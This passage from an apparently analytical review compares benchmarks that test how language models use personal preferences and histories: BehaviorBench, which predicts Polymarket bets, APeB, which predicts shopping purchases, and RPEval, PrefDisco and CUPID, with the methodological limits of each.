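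A script written in advance determines when a preference changes, and a jury of language models judges how clearly the user has expressed it. Annotators' choices then determine which strategies are acceptable, although the annotators were choosing for an invented person. None of the five strategies is to ignore the preference and just answer the request, and the jury rated personal information as moderately or highly relevant in about 95% of turns. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model detects that a preference has become unreliable, and much less whether it detects that a reliable preference is irrelevant to the request.

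### What people bet on and bought

A benchmark can use records of what people actually did as the right answers. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used public records from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Models had to predict the decisions of 2,000 accounts from their earlier bets.

In one task, the model predicts whether an account will end up with more YES or NO shares. If an account buys 80 YES shares, sells 20 of them and buys 20 NO shares, it finishes with 60 YES and 20 NO. The right answer is YES, with a confidence of 60/80, or 0.75. Predictions without any history were right 53.1% of the time, while GPT-5.4 reached 73.2% with a written profile of the account. For predicting whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, a list of recent trades worked better than a profile, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.4% with the list.

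A bet with real money is an imperfect sign of what someone thinks. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 10 cents. Someone who gives the event a 30% chance has a good reason to buy the share, even though they expect the event not to happen. BehaviorBench would record their bet as YES. One person may also have several accounts, and some accounts are probably automated. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their labels as revealed behavior, not private belief. Predicting a bet also doesn't involve helping the person who makes it.

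Shopping is closer to an assistant's work. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 5,648 shopping sessions from a video platform with a built-in store for *APeB*. The model gets a search query, the shopper's history and the products the shopper looked at, and must pick the one they bought. The shopper looked at 14 products on average, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. One version of the task uses an early, vague query, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the other uses a later, more specific one, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

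The next table compares GPT-5.2 with UniSAR, a recommendation system trained on purchase records:

| System and query | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, vague | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.2, specific | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| UniSAR, vague | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| UniSAR, specific | 18.3% | 29.2% |

GPT-5.2 gained less than two points from the shopper's history on vague queries, where knowing the shopper should matter most. A language model that ignored the history would therefore lose very little. UniSAR gained much more, which shows that the history does contain useful information.

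The choice of alternative products matters even more. When they came from the whole dataset instead of the shopper's own session, GPT-5.2 scored 95.9% on vague queries. In that setting, matching a product to the search topic was nearly enough to pick the right one.

A purchase depends on more than what the shopper wanted. The platform decides which products appear first, and the best one may be out of stock. The item may be a gift or the cheapest tolerable option, and the shopper may regret it a week later. APeB counts every product except the one bought as wrong, even if some would have suited the shopper just as well, and an assistant that found something better would get no credit. It also includes only people who searched at least twice, looked at ten or more items and bought something within half an hour, so it excludes shoppers who left because nothing suited them.

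### Comparing the sources

| Source of the right answer | Who decides | Main error | Always applying | Never applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (RPEval) | Annotators who confirm or reject a label | They judge for an invented user | Fails the 73% of items labeled Ignore | Passes those same items |
| Hidden preferences (PrefDisco, Tsaknakis and colleagues) | A language model that writes the preferences | Simulated users invent or leak details | Works, since every hidden preference counts | Scores 0 on PrefDisco, which beats asking in 29% of combinations |
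| Preferences tied to a context (CUPID) | A language model, with human checks | Contexts are clearer than in real requests | Loses precision | Fails, since one preference always applies |
| Uncertain or revised preferences (Dey and colleagues) | A script, a jury of models and annotators | Leaving the preference out isn't an option | 33% | 67% for always checking first |
| Recorded behavior (BehaviorBench, APeB) | The person who bet or bought | Prices, product rankings and stock affect choices | Can't be tested, since nobody labeled when the history matters | About 53% on BehaviorBench; costs GPT-5.2 about two points on APeB's vague queries |

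With recorded behavior, nobody has to imagine what a user would want, but the record doesn't show which facts about the user should have affected the answer. Swapping histories between people partly tests whether those facts matter. On BehaviorBench, random profiles made predictions of the final side worse than no profile, and on APeB, models did better with a shopper's own history than with a shuffled one. Personal history therefore helps on average, but these comparisons can't identify which purchases a model should have predicted without it.
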